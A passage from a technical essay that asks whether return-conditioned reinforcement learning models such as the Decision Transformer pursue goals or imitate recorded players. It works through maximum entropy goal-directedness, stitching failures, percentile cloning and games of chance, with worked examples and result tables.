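where $n$ is the number of available actions. In words: let $\pi$ act, see how much probability the best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ gave to its actions, and subtract what a uniform guess would have scored. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a score of 1 nat means that the goal hypothesis typically gave the actions about 2.7 times the probability that guessing did.

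For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the utility of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards it scores $\log 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, since a longer game gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world and gradually enlarged the region that counted as the goal. As the goal became easier, the policies' score for it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. By the same logic, hitting an easy target is little evidence that a return-conditioned model is pursuing it.

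### The three-move game worked out

The first case is a target of 1, for which the model always plays middle. The two utility functions to test are reward, which is the number of coins received, and closeness to 1, which is minus the distance between that number and 1.

For reward, low, middle and high have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The goal hypothesis gives the middle move a probability of

$$\pi_\beta(\text{middle}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + e^{\beta} + e^{2\beta}} = \frac{1}{e^{-\beta} + 1 + e^{\beta}}.$$

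The sum $e^{-\beta} + e^{\beta}$ is smallest at $\beta = 0$, where it equals 2. So the probability of the middle move never exceeds 1/3, the same as a uniform guess, and the score is 0. Assuming a stronger desire for coins, or a stronger aversion to them, doesn't help to predict a player who always chooses middle, because it only makes the high or low move more likely.

For closeness to 1, the utilities are $-1$, 0 and $-1$, so

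$$\pi_\beta(\text{middle}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-\beta}}.$$

This approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The score is $\log 1 - \log \frac{1}{3} = \log 3$, or about 1.10 nats, the highest possible with three actions.

With a target of 2, the model always plays high. This is the best move for reward, so the score for reward is $\log 3$. Closeness to 2 must also score $\log 3$, because in this game closeness always equals the number of coins minus 2, and adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which policies it favours.

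With a target of 0, the model always plays low, which is the worst move for reward. MacDermott and colleagues allow negative values of $\beta$, which describe a policy that does badly on purpose. As $\beta$ goes to minus infinity, the probability of the low move goes to 1, so the score for reward is $\log 3$. If $\beta$ could only be zero or positive, the best prediction would again be a uniform guess, and the score would be 0. In this measure, a policy that minimises a utility function is exactly as goal-directed with respect to it as one that maximises it, and minimising it would be just as hard to do by accident.

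They mention a variant that gives a negative sign to any policy that does worse than random. The table shows both versions. In its last row, the user requests 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and closeness means closeness to the number requested each time.

| Target return | Move | Reward, original measure | Reward, signed variant | Closeness to target, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | 1.10 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
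| 1 | middle | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | high | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| All three equally often | matches the target | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

The last row is the most informative. MacDermott and colleagues say that for a system that takes instructions, the utility function should be able to depend on the instruction. When it does, the single goal of matching the request predicts every move. The goal of collecting reward has no predictive value, because a fixed preference for coins can't explain why the model takes 0, 1 and 2 of them equally often. In this game, the measure clearly counts against the strong form of the reward reading.

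Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't distinguish pursuing a target from imitating players here, because it depends only on the policy, and a perfect imitator and a perfect target-seeker have the same policy. A network trained only to predict random players therefore gets the highest possible score for pursuing its target.

### Every policy maximises something

One objection to scores like these is that we can always find a goal if we look for one. Rohin Shah argues more generally in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every system already looks like a maximiser of expected utility. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the system takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the policy maximises this function. Shah is replying to theorists who often argue that a very intelligent system will look like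 a maximiser of expected utility, since any other pattern of choices would leave it open to exploitation.

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximise some utility function, but neither is pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. A Decision Transformer with random weights also maximises some utility function, so saying that a trained one does is true but uninformative. Shah thinks that a system containing an explicit, simple utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, but that is a claim about the system's internal structure.

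MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by choosing variables that exclude the system's own actions. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness relative to its own text would reveal little, since almost any output would count as a goal. It is easier to avoid this problem with return-conditioned models, because their reward comes from the environment.

That isn't a complete defence in the three-move game, where the number of coins reveals the move. Measured against the goal of getting close to 1 coin, a broken model that ignores its target and always plays middle scores 1.10. This is as high as the working model, though the broken one is no more purposeful than the twitching robot. When the user varies the target and the models are measured against the goal of getting close to the requested number, the working model still scores 1.10, but the broken one scores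 only about 0.05. Its score is slightly above 0 because the middle move is never more than 1 coin from any target.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the objection further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because each measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

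Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, and in another, a mouse falls into the same black hole whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are then indistinguishable, and they worry that any agent will count as directed towards things it cannot affect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for every policy when the system's actions cannot influence the goal, which seems right for a mouse whose choices make no difference.

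Their point about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Similarly, when a return-conditioned model's target is 1, its goal might be exactly 1 coin or at least 1 coin. The measure favours "exactly 1", which scores 1.10, over "at least 1", which scores only 0.41 because it doesn't explain why the model never plays high. But "play the middle move" also scores 1.10, and no amount of play in the unaltered game will distinguish it from "get exactly 1 coin". Swapping the payoffs of middle and high would distinguish them, provided the system can get information about the swap.

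Rajcic and Søgaard also object that measures like MEG treat the environment as having no other decision-makers. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This is a significant problem for the advertising systems described earlier, which bid against rivals who may respond, though it hardly matters for a simulated robot or a single-player game.

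Looking inside the network may not avoid these problems. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of networks, the values their units take while processing an input. Some networks had learned from a sparse loss function and others from a dense one, and Xu and Rivera treated sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that very different internal states can implement the same goal, so a classifier trained on some systems may fail on others. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be very good at finding cheese while internally tracking only something yellow.

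Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both performed at chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the result is too weak to support that. They concede that the type of classifier they used might explain the failure. They also looked at raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera looked at activations, and sorting points into two classes is a weak example of having a goal.

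The difference between weights and activations matters especially for return-conditioned models, because a Decision Transformer has the same weights whether its target return is 1 or 2. A classifier given only the weights must therefore produce the same output in both cases. Only the activations can show how the network uses the target. The contrast between sparse and dense losses may also not transfer to a network trained to copy recorded moves.

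Rajcic and Søgaard recommend placing systems in realistic simulations and observing how they behave under different constraints. They don't regard existing measures as fundamentally misguided, and are open to using them as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions and use them only in suitable settings.

### What a named goal can still tell us

Much of the argument is about whether a system has goals in general, and which goal is really its own. It is easier to give a definite answer about how goal-directed a policy is with respect to a given utility function. Two researchers who compute maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the same policy will get the same number if they use the same game, available moves and utility function. They still have to choose the utility function, but for return-conditioned models the choice isn't arbitrary, because the target and reward interpretations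 each specify one.

The three-button game from the previous section shows what this can achieve. When the user asks for 5 coins, the imitator presses green (5 or nothing) four times in five and red (always 5) otherwise, the target-seeker presses red, and the reward-seeker presses blue (20 or nothing). These are their scores under the signed variant:

| Policy | Closeness to 5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
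| Imitator | 0.15 | −0.59 |
| Target-seeker | 1.10 | −0.04 |
| Reward-seeker | −1.10 | 1.10 |

The policies that were indistinguishable in the three-move game now have very different scores. If a real model scored 0.15 for closeness to its target in a game this simple, we would have good reason to doubt that it was competently pursuing the target. A high score would be weaker evidence that it was, since an imitator trained on different records might have pressed red more often.

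The imitator scores −0.59 for reward because it presses green, which yields the fewest coins on average. It presses green because 80 of the 100 recorded players did, not to avoid coins. The negative score means that a mild aversion to coins would predict its moves fairly well. Whether anything in the network corresponds to such an aversion depends on its internal computation.

To compute the score, researchers must be able to run other policies in the same environment, which is easy in an Atari game but hard in a live advertising market. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may become intractable in complex settings, and their experiments used only a small grid.

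The score also covers only the situations a policy meets, so on its own it misses the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues consider essential. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing it in altered environments might fix this. In the three-move game, if the user requests each number equally often, swapping the payoffs of low and high lowers the frozen model's signed score for matching the target from 1.10 to about −0.21. Retraining the model on records of the new game brings the score back to 1.10.

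## When does asking for a high return lead to the same choices as maximising reward?

In the three-move game, a model that copies the players who got 2 coins makes the same move as a player who wants as many coins as possible. The two also agree in much larger games, as long as outcomes don't depend on luck and the training data include the best possible play. If the data don't include the best play, the two can choose different moves, even when the data contain enough information to work it out.

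### Reweighting the recorded players

Suppose a return-conditioned model has fitted its training data perfectly, and the user asks for a return of $R$. Its probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then the share of recorded players who took $a$, among those who were in $s$ and went on to earn exactly $R$. Bayes' rule splits this into three parts:

$$\pi(a\mid s,R)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(R\mid s,a)}{P_\mu(R\mid s)} .$$

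Here $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the behaviour policy's overall probability of taking the action. $P_\mu(R\mid s,a)$ is the chance that a recorded player who took it then earned $R$, and $P_\mu(R\mid s)$ is that chance for all players in that state. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula and describes it as reweighting the recorded behaviour. The model starts from how often players took each action, and makes an action more likely if the requested return followed it more often than average.

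For example, suppose 100 players reach a fork in a game without luck, and 90 go left while 10 go right. Their later moves vary, so players who take the same turning can finish with different totals. The best possible total is 10 coins, and only one player gets it, after going right. If the user asks for 10 coins, the probability of going right is $0.1 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 1$. It doesn't matter that success was rare, because the formula divides by the probability of success. Suppose also that 30 of the players who went left and 5 of those who went right finished with 4 coins. A model asked for 4 coins goes left with probability 30/35, or about 0.86.

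The formula depends on what the recorded players did after the action, not on the model's own later moves. This caused the odd opening move in the game of diamonds and hearts described earlier.

### Worlds without luck

In a deterministic world, the state and the action fix the reward and the next state. Suppose at least one recorded episode earned the highest possible return, and the user asks for this return. An action has a positive probability only if some recorded player took it and earned that return, so the model never takes an action that rules it out. The program then subtracts the reward from the requested return. The remainder is the highest return possible from the new state, and at least one recorded player earned it from there. The same argument applies at every later step, so the model plays optimally even if nearly all the recorded players were bad.

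A similar result holds for any return in the records. Let $s_t$ stand for everything that has happened up to step $t$, and multiply the formula over a whole episode. Without luck, the numerator at each step equals the denominator at the next, so these terms cancel. For a trajectory $\tau$ that earns $R$, this leaves

$$\pi(\tau\mid R)=\frac{\mu(a_1\mid s_1)\,\mu(a_2\mid s_2)\cdots\mu(a_T\mid s_T)}{P_\mu(R\mid s_1)},$$

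while every other trajectory has a probability of zero. This is the probability of drawing $\tau$ at random from the episodes that earned $R$. This is why a perfect imitator in a game without luck earns exactly what the user asks for. If $R$ is the highest possible return, watching the model play can't show which of the three readings is right.

Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer with a small task of this kind, finding the shortest path to a goal on a graph of 20 points joined by one-way links. Each step lost the player 1 point until they reached the goal, so the return was minus the length of the path. The training data were 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no examples of deliberate navigation. The trained model's paths were nearly as short as the shortest possible.

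Chen and colleagues did not give the model the length of the shortest path. In this task, the model predicted returns as well as actions. At each point on the graph, they multiplied its probability for a path of length $k$ by a weight proportional to $(11-k)^{10}$, which gives a one-step path ten billion times the weight of a ten-step path. The preference for short paths came from this handwritten weighting, since the network had learned only which lengths were plausible from each point and which moves went with each length.

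Some of the random walks happened to include a shortest path, which the model could repeat. But 15.8% of its paths didn't appear in any single walk, so it must have joined parts of different walks, which is called stitching. The procedure probably made stitching easier, because it chose a new return to request at every point instead of subtracting rewards from an initial request.

The Decision Transformer was also trained on random play in the Key-to-Door task, where the player has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third. Random players succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000 of their episodes. A network that simply cloned the successful random episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time, so a model can learn this purposeful-looking behaviour by copying players who were not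 trying to reach the door.

### Maximising reward by inference

The theory of control as inference gives a more general reason for this agreement. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, replaces the question "which actions earn the most reward?" with "which actions did the player probably take, given that every step was optimal?" For each step, Levine introduces a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, which means that the step was optimal, and makes it more probable when the reward is higher:

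$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r_t/\alpha}.$$

The rewards need a constant subtracted so that none is positive, since a probability can't exceed 1. The number $\alpha$, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in reward matter. If there is no luck and all actions are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on every step being optimal gives

$$p(\tau\mid O_1=\dots=O_T=1)\;\propto\;e^{(r_1+\dots+r_T)/\alpha}.$$

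The trajectory with the highest return is the most probable, and trajectories with lower returns are exponentially less probable. Levine shows that the resulting policy is exactly the one that maximises expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a bonus for randomness. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the bonus disappears and the policy becomes an ordinary reward maximiser. For a single choice, these are the same policies that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) uses to represent imperfect pursuit of a goal.

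Return conditioning requires an exact total, whereas Levine's variable only favours higher rewards. It also starts from what the recorded players did, whereas Levine starts with equal probabilities. This second difference matters less than it might seem because, as Levine points out, we can move unequal starting probabilities into the reward by adding $\alpha \log \mu(a\mid s)$ to the reward for each action.

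Suppose that 20% of recorded players choose an action that pays 1 coin, and the other 80% choose one that pays nothing. With a temperature of 1, inference gives the paying action a probability of

$$\frac{0.2\,e}{0.2\,e+0.8}\approx 0.40 .$$

With a temperature of 0.25, the probability rises to about 0.93. We can describe this policy either as typical behaviour shifted towards success or as the policy of a maximiser that gets a bonus for randomness and loses points for unusual moves, since both descriptions give the same probabilities.

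So doing inference doesn't rule out pursuing reward, since inference of this kind is a way of maximising reward. But the equivalence is between policies, and a table of counts could implement the same policy without comparing any outcomes. The equivalence also fails when outcomes depend on luck, because conditioning on success then includes assuming good luck.

### How much coverage the guarantee needs

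Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far return conditioning can go wrong when the world is slightly random. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly, and has three conditions:

1. From every starting state, at least a fraction $c$ of the recorded episodes earn the requested return. They call this return coverage.
2. At each step, the reward or next state differs from its usual value with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
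3. The requested return falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's run-time loop.

If an episode lasts $T$ steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{average return requested}-\text{average return obtained}\;\le\;\varepsilon\left(\frac1c+2\right)T^2 .$$

In a ten-step game, the return can't exceed 10. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and one episode in a hundred earned the requested return, the average shortfall is at most 1.02. If only one in a thousand did, the limit rises to 10.02, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the shortfall is zero for any positive $c$. The user still has to know the highest possible return to ask for it.

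With a finite dataset, low coverage is a problem even in a deterministic world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game with two branches, which the recorded players choose equally often. On the good branch, the right move pays 1 coin each time, but players make it one time in ten. On the poor branch, the right move pays half a coin, and players make it half the time. Earning 3 coins takes three right moves on the good branch, which has a probability of 1/1,000, or six on the poor branch, which has a probability of 1/64. A model asked for 3 coins therefore takes the poor branch about 94% of the time.

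The model may still get its 3 coins, as a target-seeker would, but it has chosen the branch where fewer coins can be earned. In a 20-step game, the user would have to ask for more than 10 coins before the good branch became more likely. Fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion would have earned that much. A value-based method can work with far less data, because it only needs records of the individual moves and can chain them together.

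The researchers found a similar problem when they trained neural networks on records of a point moving randomly around a plane. In one version, a ring with a penalty surrounded the goal, so a walk that reached the goal usually lost more reward than it gained. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. They performed well when the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, even though the data came from the same random walk. The models' success depended heavily on whether an episode's total return indicated that it contained behaviour worth copying.

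### When nobody recorded the best course

The problem is worse if the best course doesn't appear in the data at all. Consider a small deterministic game with three recorded runs:

| Run | Start | First move | What happened next | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | x, which pays nothing and leads to M | The player made a bad move at M | 0 |
| 2 | A | y, which pays 0.5 and ends the game | – | 0.5 |
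| 3 | B | A move that pays nothing and leads to M | The player made a good move at M | 1 |

The best course from A is to choose x and then make the good move at M, which earns 1. Nobody did this, but run 1 shows how to get to M and run 3 shows what to do there. A value-based method can combine them. It learns from run 3 that M is worth 1 and passes that value back to x:

$$Q(A,x)=0+\max_a Q(M,a)=1,\qquad Q(A,y)=0.5 .$$

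It therefore chooses x. The highest return recorded from A is 0.5, and a return-conditioned model asked for that much chooses y. If the user asks for 1 at A, an imitator has nobody to copy because nobody who started there earned 1, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A target-seeker asked for 1 and a reward-seeker would both choose x if they knew everything in the records.

If a model sees only the current state, a user could get the full coin by asking for 0 at A, which selects x, and then for 1 at M, which selects the good move. But the user would have to know the route already. A Decision Transformer would probably fail even with these requests, because its input includes the earlier steps, and the only recorded player who came to M from A made the bad move. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the same point about histories with a very similar example.

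They also tested whether neural networks would generalise well enough to avoid this problem. In their "stitch-easy" dataset, some records move up from the starting area, while others begin on the left and move to the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it always kept moving up, as the records from the start did. RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network that receives only the current state and the desired average reward, did almost as well as the value-based methods. The researchers then made a "stitch-hard" dataset by adding records that go right from the start, and RvS failed too. They concluded that in the easy version RvS had left the start in the usual direction, and that the requested return had guided it only once it reached places where that return pointed to the goal.

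### Recent attempts to add stitching

Researchers still compare methods on this problem. *QHyer* (2026) examines a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Different policies supplied the records for different regions of the maze. Every failed episode has the same return, whether the robot nearly reached the goal or wandered off at the start, so the return-to-go doesn't help the model choose between them. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method, does reach the goal by stitching.

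Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, keep the usual training loss but change the return that the program asks for. At each step, it asks for the highest return that any recorded player earned from the current state, instead of what remains of the previous request. They prove that, for a perfectly fitted model, this does at least as well as subtracting rewards from any initial request found in the data. In their experiments, it outperformed both the Decision Transformer and RvS.

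In the game with A and M, this is only a partial fix. The program would ask for 1 at M but only 0.5 at A, so the model would choose y and never get to M. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a version that considers several steps at once, and prove that with enough steps it can find the best policy the data support. They also describe earlier fixes. QDT uses a learned value function to change the recorded returns, and could relabel x at A with a return of 1. Elastic Decision Transformer shortens the history when the earlier steps are unhelpful.

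Stitching may not always need a special algorithm. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) points out that outside small, tabular problems, trajectories never cross at exactly the same state, so any method has to generalise between similar states. In its experiments, Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the outcomes of complete episodes instead of passing values from state to state, could also stitch. The results also suggest that a larger network may help more than a different algorithm. The Decision Transformer isn't a Monte Carlo value estimator, but it also learns from complete returns, so its failures on small tests may not carry over to much larger networks.

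### Cloning only the best episodes

If a return-conditioned model mostly reproduces successful records, cloning those records directly should work about as well. Chen and colleagues checked their own method by doing this, which they call percentile behaviour cloning, and the table gives some of their results. A score of 100 matches an expert policy for the robots (Hopper and Walker) and a professional player for the Atari games (Breakout and Pong). "Medium" data come from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. "Medium-replay" data come from a policy's training up to that level.

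| Task | Decision Transformer | Clone of top 10% | Clone of top 25% | Clone of all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| Walker, medium | 74.0 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 36.9 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 85.2 |

The Decision Transformer and the best clone usually get similar scores on robot tasks. Chen and colleagues report averages over eight robot datasets of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning the top 10% of the data, though the individual Decision Transformer scores in their table average 54.9. The comparison slightly favours cloning, because they could find the best percentage only by running each clone in the environment.

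The Atari results are different because there was much less data. Discarding 90% of it left the clone with too little to learn from, whereas the Decision Transformer could use all of it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, since its guarantees for the two methods are nearly the same, except that percentile cloning learns from only a fraction of the data. A network doesn't need a goal to learn from poor episodes. Even a bad Breakout player usually moves the paddle towards the ball, and the network can use that when it predicts how a good player moves.

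Comparisons with value-based methods are mixed. Chen and colleagues report an average score of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer across nine robot datasets, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method at the time. On the Atari game Qbert, CQL scored 104.2 and the Decision Transformer 15.4. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested newer value-based methods and found that they did better on most of their datasets, especially the mazes, which require stitching. The Decision Transformer did better than these methods on a pen-handling dataset of 25 human demonstrations, which were already good.

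The imitation reading predicts that, when data are plentiful, cloning the best episodes will do about as well as asking for a high return. A match on these robot tasks is weak evidence for that reading, because none of the tasks involves random outcomes and the other readings predict similar scores if the data include excellent play. The mazes are more informative because the best route has to combine parts of several episodes.

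### Asking for more than anyone achieved

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the first return-to-go above the theoretical maximum, hoping to get better play. Given such a request, a target-seeker or a reward-seeker should get the highest return it can, while an imitator has no trajectory in the data with that return to imitate.

Chen and colleagues found that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could ask for more than the highest recorded return, and took this as a sign that the model sometimes extrapolates. To look more closely at what happens beyond the data, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained RvS and the Decision Transformer on three datasets from the simulated Walker robot. On the dataset with mostly poor episodes, RvS improved as the request rose to around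 the highest recorded return, and got much worse beyond that. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady on all three datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this steadiness arises because the Decision Transformer gives little weight to returns unlike any it saw in training, not because it does its best when the target is out of reach. It can do this because it receives returns and states as separate tokens, which lets it choose its action from the states. They tested this explanation by joining each return and state into a single token, which makes the return harder to ignore. The modified model followed the requested return closely and quickly got worse when the request went beyond the data. This result fits their explanation, but the change may have affected the network in other ways, and they didn't trace how the original model used its return tokens.

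They also trained RvS to respond to impossible requests by imitating the best recorded episodes. During training, they raised the recorded returns of those episodes to impossible levels and penalised RvS for departing from the recorded actions. Combined with giving more weight to good episodes, this improved RvS's performance on the robot tasks by 18%. So good performance in response to an impossible request doesn't show that a model is seeking reward, since researchers can train an imitator to do this. The collapse of RvS is stronger evidence that it was seeking neither the target nor reward, because a competent model pursuing either has no reason to perform worse when the target rises.

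### A weak method or a missing goal?

A defender of the agent view can reply that failing to stitch shows that the method is weak, not that the model lacks a goal. A beginner at chess wants to win but still misses winning combinations. Methods designed to maximise reward also fail, and this doesn't mean their training aims at something else. TD3+BC, a value-based method, struggled on stitch-hard, and CQL succeeded in only 13.3% of Key-to-Door episodes after training on the same 10,000 random episodes as the Decision Transformer.

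But these failures have different causes. CQL failed because its value estimates were wrong, and with accurate estimates it would pick up the key. Chess players likewise miss fewer combinations as they improve. In the game with A and M, though, a return-conditioned model asked for 0.5 chooses y even if it has fitted the data perfectly. More runs from the same players wouldn't help, because those who go from A to M would keep failing there.

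The reply is more convincing when the user asks for 1 at A. No training example contains that request, so the loss doesn't determine what the network should do. It could choose x without fitting the records any worse, and a larger network might well do so. It would then no longer be copying whole episodes, but it still might not be working out where x leads. It could be treating A as similar to B and making a similar move.

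The type of mistake also matters. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added records that went right from the start, neither the goal nor the route to it changed, so a system that was looking for the goal, however badly, would have had no new reason to go right. But the extra records did change what players usually did from the start, which is what an imitator copies.

Liu and colleagues' fix supports the same interpretation. They train the network with the usual loss, and a separate function searches the recorded returns for the highest one to request. If the complete system then stitches, it may be reasonable to say that it pursues reward. But the search for more reward happens in the function that sets the target, and the network still predicts what players who earned that return would do.

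Failing to stitch therefore suggests that the model lacks the goal, doesn't know how the moves connect, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the model's knowledge directly. They could start it at B and check that it earns the coin through M. They could also train it to predict states, then check whether it expects x to lead from A to M. If it passed both checks and still chose y when asked for 1 at A, ignorance of the route would be a poor explanation for that choice.

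## How do the two differ when outcomes depend on luck?

Anyone who repeats the moves of a player who earned 5 coins will also earn 5 in a game without luck, but may lose in a game of chance. When luck is involved, a model that copies winners can therefore choose quite differently from a system that is trying to win, even if both have unlimited data.

### Two gambles and a safe option

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a one-move game. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, so it averages −2.5. A large gamble gives 5 or −15 with equal probability, so it averages −5. The recorded players choose at random.

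In 600 records, each action appears about 200 times. Around 300 records end with a return of 1: all 200 safe choices and the 100 small gambles that won. A model that fits these data perfectly and receives a target of 1 therefore takes the small gamble one time in three. Its average return is

$$\tfrac13(-2.5)+\tfrac23(1)\approx -0.17 .$$

More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

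The highest payoff is 5, and every player who got it had taken the large gamble. A model asked for 5 therefore always takes that gamble and loses 5 on average, whereas the random players lose only about 2.17. Asking for −15, the lowest payoff, produces the same play, because everyone who lost 15 had also taken the large gamble.

| Target | Perfectly fitted model | Its average return | Target-seeker | Reward-seeker |
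|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | large gamble | −5 | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe (2/3) or small gamble (1/3) | −0.17 | safe | safe |
| −6 | small gamble | −2.5 | small gamble | safe |
| −15 | large gamble | −5 | large gamble | safe |

With a target of 5, the target-seeker chooses the safe action because it misses by 4, while the large gamble misses by 10 on average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that asking for a high return favours actions with a chance of a very good result (a high upper tail) over actions with a high average. But some goal-directed systems would favour the same actions. A system whose only goal was to get exactly 5 coins, with all misses equally bad, would take the large gamble because nothing else can pay 5. The request for 1 is a better test because the safe action then has the highest average return, the smallest average miss and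 the best chance of hitting the target exactly. A competent system with any of these aims would choose it every time.

### Better at one thing and worse at another

Conditioning on a result does make that result more likely in this game. If success means finishing with exactly 5 coins, the random players succeed one time in six and the model succeeds half the time. If it means finishing with exactly 1, the rate rises from 1/2 to 5/6. For any single choice, let $\mu(a)$ be the proportion of players who took action $a$ and $p(a)$ its chance of success. The model's success rate is then

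$$\frac{\sum_a \mu(a)\,p(a)^2}{\sum_a \mu(a)\,p(a)},$$

which is never below the players' own rate, $\sum_a \mu(a)\,p(a)$.

The average number of coins can still fall, because this definition of success ignores the size of the losses. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the failures of return conditioning in games of chance to this kind of mismatch between the definition of success and the evaluation measure. The paper finds that when the two match, conditioning is a conservative way to improve a policy, and its weakness is that it improves the policy too little.

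*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) includes a test with two slot machines that has no such mismatch, since every payoff is 0 or 1. In one version, the better machine pays out 90% of the time but gets only 10% of the recorded plays, while the worse machine pays out 10% of the time and gets the other 90%. In 1,000 recorded plays, each machine produces about 90 wins, so a model conditioned on a win chooses each machine equally often and wins half the time. That is much better than the players' 18%, but a reward-seeking agent that knew the odds would win 90% of the time. Cloning only the winning plays gives the same even split.

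### When a target is reliable

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for when a perfectly fitted model will always hit its target. Let $h_t$ be the history up to and including the current state, and $z$ the target. For simplicity, treat each reward as part of the next state. The trajectories in the data that met the target have the distribution

$$P(\tau\mid z)=P(s_1\mid z)\prod_t P(a_t\mid h_t,z)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z).$$

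When the model runs, it can reproduce the action probabilities $P(a_t\mid h_t,z)$, but the environment supplies the next state with its ordinary probability, $P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$. From a given starting state, the model therefore reproduces the successful records only if

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z)=P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

at every step. In words, once we know the history and the action, learning that the episode met the target must tell us nothing more about what the environment did next. The theorem works in both directions: targets that satisfy this condition are reliable, and others are not.

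A target of 5 fails the condition in the gambling game. The large gamble wins half the time overall, but every time in the records that ended with 5. No policy could have produced only those records, because any policy that took the gamble would also have produced losses. In a deterministic game, the condition always holds because the action determines what happens next.

Paster and colleagues point out that researchers usually test these models on Atari games and simulated robots, which are deterministic or nearly so. Good scores on these tests can't show how a model would handle a gamble with a low expected return.

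### Three games of chance

Paster and colleagues tested return conditioning, the value-based method CQL and their own method, ESPER, on three games. The first was the gambling game, for which they collected 100,000 steps of random play. The second was Connect Four, in which two players drop tiles into columns and try to get four in a row. The opponent usually played well, but had a 20% chance of not using the rightmost column. The third was a version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile.

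The table gives the highest average score for each method. The maximum possible is 1 in every game.

| Game | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result is close to the −0.17 calculated above, given a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs. Lack of information can't explain the result, because each action appears tens of thousands of times in the data. That is enough to work out its average payoff, as CQL's perfect score confirms.

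The Connect Four result is harder to interpret. Return conditioning did worse than ESPER but better than CQL, which is trained to maximize return. We therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether a system is seeking reward, and the kind of mistake it makes is more informative. On their project website, Paster and colleagues report that the return-conditioned player sometimes plays as though the opponent will slip up. For example, a player might threaten to complete a line in the rightmost column. If the opponent blocks, the player may go on to lose, and the game is then not in the set of wins. In every game won immediately by this threat, the opponent failed to block.

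ESPER improved with more training data, but return conditioning did not. A different architecture is unlikely to help either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most of the standard robot datasets without using a transformer, which suggests that the conditioning accounts for most of the performance.

### Taking luck out of the target

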